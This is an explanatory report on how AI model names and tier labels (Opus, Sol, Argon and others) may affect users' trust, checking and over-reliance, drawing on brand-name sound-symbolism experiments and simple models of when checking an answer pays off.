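# How AI model names and tier labels shape user trust and reliance

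## What AI model names say, and what trust and reliance mean

Companies sell large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, under names such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Many people see the name in a menu, beside a price or in a headline before they can judge the model. Someone who asks about a contract or a rash may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one even after reading it. A name might therefore affect how far people believe what a model writes and how carefully they check it. If a grand name leads people to accept wrong answers, or a modest one leads them to reject right ones, companies have a reason to consider that when they choose names.

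Researchers have seldom varied only an AI model's name and measured how users behave. Most of the evidence comes from related research: marketing experiments on product names, experiments in which people use AI systems under different descriptions, the long dispute over driver-assistance names such as Autopilot, and observation of chatbot users. How far this evidence applies to AI model names depends on what a person can learn from a name and which meaning of "trust" is used.

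### The parts of a model name

A model name can have up to five parts, including a family name, a version number and a tier label. The family name identifies a company's line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. The version number, such as the 6.2 in GPT-6.2 Astra, marks the generation. The tier label shows where the model ranks within the company's range. For example, Haiku is the tier label in Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest current Claude.

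A mode label describes how a model runs rather than which model it is. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the mode label Instant gives fast replies to everyday questions, while Medium, High and Extra High make the model "think" for longer (generate more intermediate reasoning before it answers). Google includes the mode in the name of Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, a voice model for conversations that need more reasoning. Tier and mode are usually separate choices, so the tier label alone does not determine how much work goes into an answer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three tiers, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) explained that paying users could pair any tier with different reasoning settings. Anthropic's customer guide *Claude models explained* notes that a higher tier on a low setting is sometimes more efficient than a smaller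 model.

Some models also carry a status label, which marks how finished or how available they are. The label "Preview" can mean that a model may be too rough to depend on, or that its developer considers it too capable to release widely. At the end of November 2026, Google still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a Preview model. Older Google documentation, reposted on Apidog, warns that a Preview model "may not be suitable for production use" and has tighter usage limits. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners from April 2026. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did this because it at first considered models of that class too dangerous for general release.

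### The ranges in December 2026

The table lists the newest model in each tier and the use its company recommends it for. Anthropic and OpenAI rank their tiers, so their models appear from highest tier to lowest. Google Cloud's product list, *Google models*, does not rank the four Gemini 4 models, so they appear in alphabetical order.

| Company | Model | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | The hardest technical work |
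| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Most coding and knowledge work |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Everyday tasks, at a balance of quality, cost and speed |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | High-volume work where speed and cost matter most |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest projects |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday professional work |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | Fast work with images, screens and text |
| | GPT-6 Luna | Focused, high-volume tasks at the lowest cost |
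| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Deep work on complex tasks |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Deep work on complex tasks |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyday work where speed and efficiency matter |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | Demanding coding and reasoning with short waits |

OpenAI has given the clearest account of its names. It introduced the scheme in June 2026 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The number stands for the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna stand for "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence". The tiers have since advanced separately, as planned. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI moved only the top two to 6.2, which left Terra at 6.1 and Luna at 6.

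Anthropic's guide describes what each model class is for but does not explain the literary names. The company did explain the names in its newest tier. Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)*, a summary of the June 2026 launch post, traces Fable to the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", a near equivalent of the Greek *mythos*. The names are meant to be near-synonyms because the two products are nearly the same. A summary of the same launch by gmagazine adds that the products have separate names because their safeguards differ.

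Google's product list gives no reason for naming models after chemical elements, and the names seem only loosely tied to particular models. *谷歌Gemini 4“Argon”即将发布，消息称内部测试“Carbon”新版本* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 relaying a Business Insider report, says that Google staff tested variants under the code names Argon, Barium and Carbon, and that the model the public knows as Argon was called "Barium-B" inside the company.

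### Could a stranger put them in order?

Suppose someone who has never used these products has to sort the tier labels from weakest to strongest. Random guessing would produce the correct order one time in six with three labels and one time in twenty-four with four.

People unfamiliar with the models should do better than chance at ranking Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A haiku has three lines, a sonnet has fourteen, and an opus is a major work. In *Future-Proof Naming*, an essay on product names, Willems considers the metaphor imprecise but good enough for many people to see the intended order. But nothing in the fourth name, Fable, suggests a rank above Opus. Someone sorting the names by length would probably misplace it near Haiku, since one of Aesop's fables takes up a paragraph. Willems attributes the problem to the name Opus, which left no obvious room above it.

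People can put OpenAI's names in order only if they pick the right scale. From lightest to heaviest, they are Luna (the Moon), Terra (the Earth) and Sol (the Sun), which matches the order of the products. Willems, who has a particular interest in space, first ordered them by distance from the Earth and got Terra, Luna, Sol. He also asked what could come after the Sun, since few people know how heavy any other star is. OpenAI chose Astra, Latin for "stars". The Sun is itself a star, so someone new to the names has little to go on beyond a feeling that many stars rank above one.

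The software engineer Osmani took the opposite view of the same three names in *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"*. He found them coherent and memorable, and thought they made the tiers "much clearer". He and Willems disagree less than it seems, because Osmani had read the announcement, and names can be easy to remember once explained but hard to work out without an explanation. Willems's test is the relevant one for a first-time user facing a menu. But both men are well-informed readers and neither surveyed anyone, so the share of ordinary users who could sort the cards is unknown.

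Users can infer little about how Google's models rank from their element names. Atomic numbers give the order Hydrogen, Carbon, Neon, Argon. Hydrogen is the light, fast model, as that order suggests, but Google does not treat Argon as the top one. Google's Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Argon on 30 September as the company's frontier model, meaning one of its most capable. Seven weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, offered "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost, and Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*. Google Cloud describes Carbon and Argon with the same sentence, so customers cannot learn from the descriptions which is better. The code names Argon, Barium and Carbon could mean that the names follow alphabetical order by release date, but the product list does not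 confirm this. Google's older labels were plainer, since few English speakers would rank Flash-Lite above Flash.

Tier order alone does not show which of two models is better, because the version number also matters. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on eleven benchmarks, or standard tests. Opus, the lower tier with the higher version number, leads on ten of them, including one coding test by 45.5% to 32.4%. On the eleventh, the leader depends on which of two scoring methods is used. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, however, places GPT-6.1 Sol below GPT-6 Astra, the higher tier with the lower version number, and describes Sol's performance as "near-Astra". A user who always chose the higher version number, or always chose the higher tier, would therefore pick the weaker model in one of these two cases.

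Version numbers can't be compared between companies, since each company counts its own releases. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows in Anthropic's table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4%, the reverse of the order of their version numbers. The order differs on other tests in the table.

### Two names for one model, several models behind one name

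Different names can suggest different levels of ability even when the underlying model is the same. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest example. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that they share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. When the safeguards don't intervene, the two perform almost identically. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks.

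Google marks a similar split with a suffix. Gemini 4 Neon for cyber is a version of Gemini 4 Neon for defensive security work, open only to approved customers, and readers can tell from the name that the two are related. Readers can connect Fable and Mythos by name only if they know the etymology. Someone who has heard of Mythos as the model too dangerous to release would have no reason to suspect that Fable is the same model.

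The opposite case is at least as common, and it matters more for measuring trust. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a different model usually answers, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This affects a minority of users. Nolan reported that Anthropic's early data at the launch of Fable 5 showed at least 95% of sessions running on Fable throughout. But a biologist whose questions are often flagged could form an opinion of "Fable" largely from Opus 5's answers.

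The name a user sees in ChatGPT may not identify the model that answers. A user who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI tells customers who cannot find Sol that the entry "is not labeled Sol". Pro is the name of a subscription, a thinking level and two models, one of which, GPT-6 Pro, runs on Astra. When subscribers on the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at the Medium level. People on the free plan can press Think for harder questions, which GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest tier of the previous generation, then answers. OpenAI went further in 2025, when it used the single name GPT-5 for a system in which a router picked the model. A study that records only the name on the screen may therefore attribute one model's answers to another.

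### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that a system will give good answers or act well. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, for instance by asking people how strongly they agree that a system is dependable. Reliance is how the user acts on the system's output, by accepting, checking or rejecting it. A user can trust a system without relying on it, and vice versa.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and its measure is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, measured as the share of right answers that the user rejects. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user decides on each:

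| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%, and over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The user makes the correct decision 84 times, only four more than someone who accepts everything.

The two rates should be reported separately because the overall acceptance rate hides them. This user accepts 88 answers. Another might also accept 88, made up of 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones, with under-reliance of 10% and over-reliance of 80%. Calculating either rate also requires an answer key. Researchers can have one in a laboratory because they choose the questions, but nobody has marked which answers were wrong in records of ordinary chatbot use. Those records mostly show whether people accepted the answers, or just which model they picked.

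A model's name is the same above every answer, so it can't help the user tell which of the hundred answers are wrong. Unless it changes how carefully the user checks, it can only make them more or less willing to accept answers in general, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a more impressive name leads the user in the table to accept 79 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Under-reliance drops to about 1% and over-reliance rises to 80%, while correct decisions barely change, from 84 to 83. Whether the user is worse off depends on how harmful each mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with drug doses, the total harm rises from 124 units to 161. If rejecting a right answer is ten times as harmful, as it might be in brainstorming, where a bad idea is easy to drop, the total falls from 52 to 26.

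Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. A user who expects the model above to be right about 80% of the time has calibrated trust, but may well still accept 12 of the 20 wrong answers, because knowing the average doesn't help the user spot which answers are wrong. Averages also mix tasks. A model that is right 95% of the time on grammar and 50% of the time on tax law warrants a different level of trust for each, but the user sees the same name for both.

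Questionnaire answers and observed reliance can also differ for more ordinary reasons. Questionnaires mostly measure trust in the system in general, while people decide whether to rely on it one answer at a time, under whatever pressure they face at that moment. Someone with a deadline in ten minutes may accept an answer from a model they distrust. A careful accountant may check every figure from a model they think excellent, because a mistake would be expensive and checking takes little effort. The trust people report also depends partly on feelings that have little to do with accuracy, such as finding the system friendly, and those feelings may fade once money or a grade is at stake.

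Observed behaviour does not always show whether the model influenced a user, because the user may have accepted an answer they would have reached anyway. Some experiments therefore ask people to commit to their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and count how often they switch. This measures influence more cleanly, but it differs from normal use, where most people ask the chatbot because they do not yet have an answer.

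## Theory: how a name could change whether a user checks an answer

A model's name may affect whether users look for mistakes, though it can't show them which answers are wrong. Someone new to a model needs an estimate, p, of how often it is right, and may have little to go on except the name. An impressive name might raise p and a modest one might lower it.

A user who knows that Anthropic ranks Opus above Haiku has good reason to expect fewer errors from Opus. The name misleads only when it moves the user's estimate, p, away from the share of answers the model gets right.

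### When checking is worth the time

Suppose that a check takes c minutes and always finds the error if there is one. An error the user misses costs L minutes more than one the user catches. The user expects an error with probability 1 − p, so checking pays when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose c is 2 minutes and L is 30 minutes. (The numbers here and in the examples that build on this one are illustrative.) Checking then breaks even at p = 0.933. A user who believes the model is right 90% of the time expects to lose 3 minutes on each unchecked answer, so a 2-minute check is worth it. If a grander name has raised the user's estimate to 95%, the expected loss is only 1.5 minutes, and the user skips the check.

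The model's accuracy determines which user is making the mistake. The table shows the average number of minutes lost over 100 answers.

| Right answers | User checks everything | User checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 200 | 900 |
| 90% | 200 | 300 |
| 95% | 200 | 150 |
| 99% | 200 | 30 |

The user who trusts the model too much loses an extra 100 minutes if it is right 90% of the time, and the user who trusts it too little wastes 50 if it is right 95% of the time. Needless checking can never waste more than the 200 minutes it takes, while the time lost by skipping checks grows with the number of errors. But a low estimate can also waste time if it puts someone off using the model and they do the whole job by hand.

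The rule also implies that names will often make no difference to whether users check. If a missed error wastes five hours, the break-even point rises to 99.3% and both users check. If it wastes 10 minutes, the point falls to 80% and neither user checks. A name changes behaviour only when it moves p across the break-even point, so an experiment whose stakes set that point too high or too low could find no effect on checking even if the name had changed what people expected.

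*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a fuller model, where a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and verify the result. A tiny difference in how well workers can spot errors may switch them from one option to another. Workers in this model also have different interests from their employers. In the example above, an employee who personally bears only 10 of the 30 minutes would skip checks that the employer wants, whatever the AI model is called.

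Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, accounts for checks that sometimes miss errors and users who choose how long to look. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a user who believes the error rate is half its true level loses about 1.5 minutes per task by Lijo's formula, including the harm from extra missed errors. A user who believes it is twice its true level loses about 1 minute. The losses rise to 33.5 minutes for a tenfold underestimate and 7 minutes for a tenfold overestimate. Anyone timing the work would still see the user with the tenfold underestimate finish about 12 minutes sooner than one with an accurate estimate, because the missed errors cause trouble only later.

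Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked briefs that another AI system had drafted. When Lijo told it that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

### Whether people's expectations affect reliance

There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking in roughly this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a trade-off between effort and benefit to explain why showing people an AI system's reasoning often fails to reduce over-reliance. If following the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation hasn't made checking any easier, so c has not changed.

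A lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), bears more directly on p. The more accurate participants expected the AI to be, the more likely they were to switch to its guess. Participants who learned that it was less accurate than they had expected relied on it less, while those who learned that it was about as accurate as they had expected did not change their behaviour.

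In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each worked through 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI. For each one, they made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and then rated their trust in the AI. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, doctors switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. High trust was therefore associated with over-reliance, and low trust with under-reliance. But the researchers did not assign trust at random, so part of the pattern may come from differences between doctors. For example, doctors who are unsure of their own judgement may both trust the AI more and accept its diagnosis more often.

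### How experience changes the estimate

The effect of a name should fade as users see how the model performs. A Beta distribution is a simple way to represent this. It describes a user's belief about the proportion of answers that are right, using two numbers that work like counts of right and wrong answers. A user who starts at Beta(19, 1) believes as if they had already seen 19 right answers and one wrong one. Their estimate is the mean, 19 out of 20, or 0.95. A user who starts at Beta(18, 2) estimates 0.90. Each new answer adds one to the matching count.

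Suppose both users see 100 answers, 90 of them right. They end at Beta(109, 11) and Beta(108, 12), with means of 0.908 and 0.900. The gap has shrunk from five points to less than one, and both users now find checking worthwhile. The first user's mean falls to the break-even point of 0.933 much earlier, after ten answers if nine are right.

Firmer beliefs take longer to change. Beta(190, 10) also has a mean of 0.95, but it is as firm as a belief based on 200 earlier answers, and the user would need 100 new ones to reach the break-even point. How many earlier answers a name is worth is an open question. Users may not see 100 answers before the model is replaced. Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Neon in its app after seven weeks, and someone asking two questions a week would have seen 14 answers by then.

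Researchers have used the same distribution to model trust in other machines, fitting the weights to each person. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), the starting numbers stand for a person's earlier good and bad experiences with automation in general. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) shows that once trust is high, a robot's failures can affect it more than its successes do. This happens even when successes and failures have equal weights. From Beta(19, 1), one right answer raises the estimate from 0.950 to 0.952, while one wrong answer lowers it to 0.905, enough to make the user start checking.

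First impressions may still affect trust after people have used a system for a while. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people's trust after 40 trials with an automated system depended mainly on how reliable it was, but also on how inclined they had been to trust automation beforehand. But that inclination is a fairly stable trait, and a belief from a product name may not last as long.

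All this assumes that users find out which answers were wrong. A user who never checks will notice only some of the errors. If the user who started at 0.95 notices two of the ten wrong answers and counts the other 98 answers as right, the estimate rises to 0.975, even though the model did worse than the user expected. To reach the break-even point in 100 answers, this user would have to notice seven of the ten errors without checking.

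Occasional checks would help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic messages based on test scores can lead people to stop verifying an AI agent's work, and suggests that, as agents improve, checking will be useful mainly for keeping users' trust calibrated. Checking one answer in ten at random would take the user above only 20 minutes per 100 answers, but it would work slowly, since there is a 35% chance that all ten checked answers would be right.

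Users' checks may also affect what companies build. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model how users and AI developers adapt to each other, treating trust as a decision to check less often. In their model, safe and widely used systems emerge only if the penalties for unsafe systems exceed the extra cost of building safe ones, and checking is easy enough for users to keep doing it at least occasionally.

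An estimate that is too low can also last, but only among people who don't use the model. Someone who assumes a modestly named model is right 60% of the time, and so never tries it, learns nothing that would change their mind. If they try it and check the answers, they soon find it is better than they thought.

### Why a name might raise or lower expectations

A name might suggest ability through its sound (sound symbolism) or seem more reassuring because it is easy to read (processing fluency). Two broader theories are about how people judge minds.

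Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth concerns a person's intentions, such as whether they are friendly and honest, and competence is the ability to act on those intentions. People judge warmth first. One dishonest act can destroy an impression of warmth, but an impression of competence survives a few mistakes, as with the absent-minded professor. When someone who seems incompetent does well, it challenges the impression that they are incompetent.

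If the same holds for AI models, a name that suggests competence should protect a model's reputation from a few wrong answers, and over-trust would fade more slowly than in the Beta example. A modestly named model that did well would gain trust quickly. The robot research suggests the opposite, that failures have extra influence when trust is high. It is the closer comparison, because Fiske and colleagues described how people judge other people.

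People do seem to judge AI systems on warmth and competence. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine studies with 3,300 participants in all. In one, 99 people described systems such as Siri and AlphaGo in their own words, and their descriptions touched on both dimensions. In later studies, participants saw systems that act independently of human direction as more competent, so a name that suggests independence should raise p.

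How competent a chatbot seems probably affects whether users check its answers more than how warm it seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show different levels of competence and warmth. Going from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 for warmth. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence had no clear effect on that. These differences came from the chatbot's replies, which give people much more to judge than a name does.

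The other theory, from *On seeing human* (2007), is that people are more likely to see human qualities in something when their knowledge of people comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict its behaviour, and when they lack human company. A human first name such as Claude might bring that knowledge to mind, and the theory predicts a larger effect on lonely users.

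In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley argue that a machine that seems to have a mind could earn more trust in its ability, because people associate thinking and planning with control over one's actions and so should expect it to do its job better. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some an autonomous one, and some the same autonomous car with the name Iris, a female identity and a human voice. In a staged crash, drivers with Iris stayed calmer than those with the plain autonomous car, judging by their heart rate and how startled they looked, but they did not report significantly higher trust. Because the name, gender and voice were added together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. The closest measure to checking less was how long drivers looked away from the simulator, but hardly anyone in any group looked away.

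### When a model falls short of its name

An impressive name might also backfire. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, set out two competing theories. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so they rate a product highly when they expect it to be good. Contrast theory holds that people react to the gap between what they expected and what they got, so they rate a product lower if they were led to expect too much than if they were led to expect less.

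The theories predict different levels of trust for the two users who saw 100 answers. In the Beta calculation, the user with the grander name ends up slightly more trusting, at 0.908 against 0.900. Assimilation would put that user above 0.908, and contrast would put them below 0.900. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) gives some support for assimilation, since it found that expectations raised by a sham description partly survived use of the system.

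Khadpe and colleagues found support for contrast. Participants planned a trip with what they believed was a chatbot, but a trained worker typed the replies without knowing which description each participant had read. Those told that the chatbot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager were more willing to keep using it (4.25 out of 5) than those told it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or "shrewd travel executive" (3.42). In a second study with five descriptions, only "toddler" brought a clear gain.

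The workers performed well, and even the participants with high expectations rated the system as more usable afterwards (3.58) than they had predicted (3.10). They were pleasantly surprised, though less so than the others, so the result does not quite show that a grand name leads to disappointment. The researchers did not test a system that failed, and they did not measure trust or whether users checked answers.

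*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) provides more direct evidence of real disappointment, drawn from interviews and Reddit posts. Job applicants who faced automated interviewers had often expected a conversation like one with ChatGPT. One applicant, whose prospective employer had promised an "AI recruiter", said the system did not live up to that description. The study links such disappointment to distrust, but people with complaints may be more likely to post, and the study had no comparison group that saw a plainer label.

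If disappointment lowers trust, it could make users of a grandly named model check its answers more or stop using it. A modest name avoids that risk but may attract fewer people. In a third study by Khadpe and colleagues, 80 people rated how likely they were to try a system from its description alone. Ratings averaged 2.95 out of 5 for descriptions that suggested high competence and 1.50 for the others, including "toddler", the one that people had liked best after using the system.

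## Experiments on the sound and gender of product names

Descriptions such as "toddler" and "shrewd travel executive" change expectations through their meaning. People also form expectations from the sound of an invented name, even though it has no meaning. Linguists began to measure this effect in the 1920s, and marketing researchers later studied it in brand names. If a vowel in a name can make a table seem larger or an ice cream creamier, it might also make an AI model seem more capable.

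### Front and back vowels

The tongue sits towards the front of the mouth for the vowel in "tee", towards the back for the vowel in "toot", and in between for the vowel in "tin" (Lowrey and Shrum, *Phonetic Symbolism and Brand Name Preference*). People tend to expect something with a front vowel in its name to be small, light and quick, and something with a back vowel to be large, heavy and slow. Among AI names, Mini has two front vowels, while Claude, Opus, Sol and Luna have a back vowel in the stressed syllable, although Luna is the lowest tier in OpenAI's range.

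In 1929, the linguist Edward Sapir asked 500 people which of two invented words, "mil" and "mal", meant a large table and which meant a small one. Futility Closet's *Sound and Sense* (2018) reports that 80% chose "mal" for the large table. Sapir also tried other word pairs and other groups, including children and Chinese speakers. The review *Forms, Mechanisms, and Roles of Iconicity in Spoken Language* reports that 75% to 96% of responses matched the word with the "a" sound to the larger object. Four years later, Sapir's student Stanley Newman found that this pattern extends across the whole range of vowels, with objects seeming larger the farther back in the mouth the vowel is pronounced.

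*Sound Symbolism in the Languages of Australia* points out that the early experiments made people choose between two contrasting words, which may have given away the expected answer. But later researchers found the same pattern with objects of many different sizes. *Using artificial intelligence to explore sound symbolic expressions of gender* reports that speakers of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean all judged "a" to be larger than "i". However, Chinese and Korean speakers judged "a" larger than "o", Japanese speakers judged "o" larger, and English speakers saw no difference. A company that sells one model worldwide can't assume that the model's name suggests the same thing everywhere.

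Researchers have not settled why vowels suggest size. The mouth opens wider for some vowels than for others, and speakers may connect the size of the opening with the size of objects. People may also have learned the link by listening, since large things tend to make lower sounds than small ones. Lowrey and Shrum mention an experiment that supports the listening explanation, in which hearing people showed the effect but deaf people who had learned to speak did not.

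Klink (2000), in *Creating Brand Names With Meaning*, applied the idea to brands. People who compared invented names expected products with front vowels in their names to be lighter, thinner, weaker, colder and more feminine than those with back vowels. *Remembering that big things sound big* reports that names with fricative consonants, such as "f" and "s", suggested something smaller, faster and softer than names with stops, such as "p" and "k", which briefly block the flow of air.

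### Frosh and Frish

In *A Sound Idea*, Yorkston and Menon (2004) asked 126 students to read a press release about a new ice cream called either Frosh or Frish. Each student saw only one name, since someone who compares two may guess that the experiment is about their sounds. The students then rated how smooth, creamy and rich they thought the ice cream would be, without tasting it. Those who read about Frosh gave higher ratings, liked the ice cream better overall and were more inclined to buy it. Most students said that the name had hardly influenced them.

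The researchers also told some students that the name was only for testing and would not appear on the finished product. Students who learned this along with the name rated Frosh and Frish about the same. Those who learned it after reading the press release still rated Frosh higher on average (5.00 versus 4.09).

In a second study, 111 students learned straight away whether the name was real. While they read, half of them also had to count how often the experimenter said "five". The table shows the average ratings for smoothness, creaminess and richness, out of 100.

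| Students' situation | Frosh | Frish |
|---|---|---|
| Not distracted, told the name was real | 63.3 | 49.2 |
| Not distracted, told it was a test name | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| Distracted, told either | 62.4 | 50.0 |

The small advantage for Frish in the second row could easily be due to chance. Students who could concentrate ignored a name they knew to be temporary, but it still influenced students who were distracted. Yorkston and Menon concluded that people automatically take in what a name suggests and need some effort to correct for it.

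The evidence for the preference for Frosh is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Each study split its students into eight groups of only about 15. The explanation depends on whether timing and distraction changed the effect of the warning. If they did not, a pattern at least as strong as the one observed would still arise by chance slightly more than 5% of the time in each study. That is just above the usual cut-off, although the paper reports both results as below it.

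Newer brain recordings also suggest that the association can be automatic. In *Size Sound Symbolism Modulates Linguistic Processing*, Glim and Rummer (2025) showed people small and large invented objects, each followed by an invented name with an "i" or an "a". Names that fitted the object's size produced a smaller N400, a brain response that tends to be larger when a word is unexpected. The difference was clearest for small objects.

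If the ice-cream result holds for AI models, a company that wants users to ignore the sound of a model's name should tell them so in the menu, beside the name. A note in the documentation would come too late for most people. People who choose a model while doing other work may also be more like the distracted students than the attentive ones.

Knowing where a name comes from might also weaken the influence of its sound. Yorkston and Menon predicted, but didn't test, that Frish would lose its influence if people knew from the start that the ice cream was named after its maker, Joseph Frish, because the sound would then carry no information about the product. By the same reasoning, people who recognise Argon and Neon as chemical elements should read less into the sounds of those names.

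### The same sound can help or hurt

Frosh sounded better because people like ice cream to be rich and creamy. For other products, a lighter sound may be an advantage. Lowrey and Shrum asked students to choose between invented names such as Brimley and Bromley, which differed only in one vowel. Each student chose names for one of four products. The table shows the average share of choices each kind of name received among the 122 students analyzed.

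| Product | Front vowel | Back vowel |
|---|---|---|
| Two-seater convertible | 63% | 37% |
| Knife | 66% | 34% |
| Sport utility vehicle | 30% | 70% |
| Hammer | 34% | 66% |

A second experiment, with 77 students, found that the preference could change even for the same product. Students chose front-vowel names 69% of the time for a beer described as cold, clean and crisp, but 42% of the time for one described as smooth, mellow and rich. Whatever the product, they generally preferred names like Pawdex to names like Pewdex, whose first vowel is the one in "puke".

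These results don't suggest that one kind of vowel makes AI models sound better in general. A front vowel may suit a model marketed for speed, and a back vowel may suit one marketed for long and difficult work. Either could mislead people about the model's accuracy, but none of these students estimated how often a product would work.

The size of the effect also depends on what people are asked to do. In *Sooo Sweeet!* (Pathak and Calvert, 2021), 61 people heard 20 invented chocolate names and rated how sweet each sounded. Names with long vowels averaged 6.18 on an 11-point scale, and names with short vowels averaged 5.66. The difference was modest even though the instructions said that customers should be able to tell a chocolate's sweetness from its name alone.

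A change in what people expect does not always change what they do. Lowrey and Shrum describe a 1990 study by Heath, Chatterjee and France that used names such as Sige and Kuge. The sounds affected how harsh the products seemed, but had no consistent effect on whether people liked them or planned to buy them.

### Feminine names and warmth

The sounds of a name can also make it seem masculine or feminine. In *The Power of a Feminine Brand Name* (2022), Pogacar, Angle and colleagues summarise experiments they published in 2021. Feminine names in English tend to be longer, end in a vowel and have the stress on a later syllable, as in Roberta compared with Robert. By these rules, Nestlé is a feminine brand name and Gap is a masculine one.

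The researchers first found that brands with feminine names ranked higher on an annual list of top brands. That correlation could have many causes, so they then ran experiments in which people chose media to watch and products to take home. Feminine names made brands seem warmer, and people were more likely to choose brands that seemed warm.

The advantage was greater for hedonic products, which people buy for pleasure. For practical products, people slightly preferred masculine names. For men's sneakers, they liked both kinds of name equally. Lowrey, who worked on both this research and the convertible study, recommends feminine names "particularly for hedonic products" in the American Marketing Association's press release *The Market Advantage of a Feminine Brand Name* (2021). According to the press release, results may differ in other languages.

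AI models serve both purposes, so a feminine name might help a chatbot that people use for company but do little for a model that reviews contracts. Many current names are hard to classify by these rules. Terra, Luna and Astra end in a vowel, as feminine names often do, but they have only two syllables and stress the first. Even if such a name made a model seem warmer, it would probably have little effect on how much users check the model's answers, since warmth raised trust much less than competence did in the chatbot study by Kadambi and colleagues.

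Other sounds may also affect warmth. *Nasal codas reduce brand warmth and preference*, by Sun, Xie and colleagues, reports that people find brands less warm and like them less when their names have syllables that end in a nasal sound, such as "n". Google's Hydrogen, Carbon, Neon and Argon all end in "n". But these are also familiar words, so people may think of their meaning, such as neon lights, and not notice the last consonant.

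Vowels may also make a name seem closer or more distant. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Sam Maglio describes asking students in New York to estimate the distance to two invented cities. They put Floon more than 200 miles away and Fleen about 150. In other studies, people felt they had less in common with someone called Don or Joan than with someone called Dean or Jean, and said they would leave larger tips for servers whose names had front vowels, like the one in Dean. But a therapist whose name had a back vowel, like the one in Joan, was better at helping people remember a bad experience from a less threatening distance, so a name that sounds close and friendly may not suit every kind of advice.

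### When people can see more than a name

Experiments with job applicants have tested how better evidence affects these impressions. In a 2025 study, Sidhu, Pexman and their colleagues showed people job advertisements that asked for a particular kind of person, such as someone co-operative, peaceful and not aggressive. People then chose which of two names suited the job better. One name had smooth consonants such as "l", "m" and "n" (for example, Liam), and the other had abrupt ones such as "p", "t" and "k" (for example, Tate).

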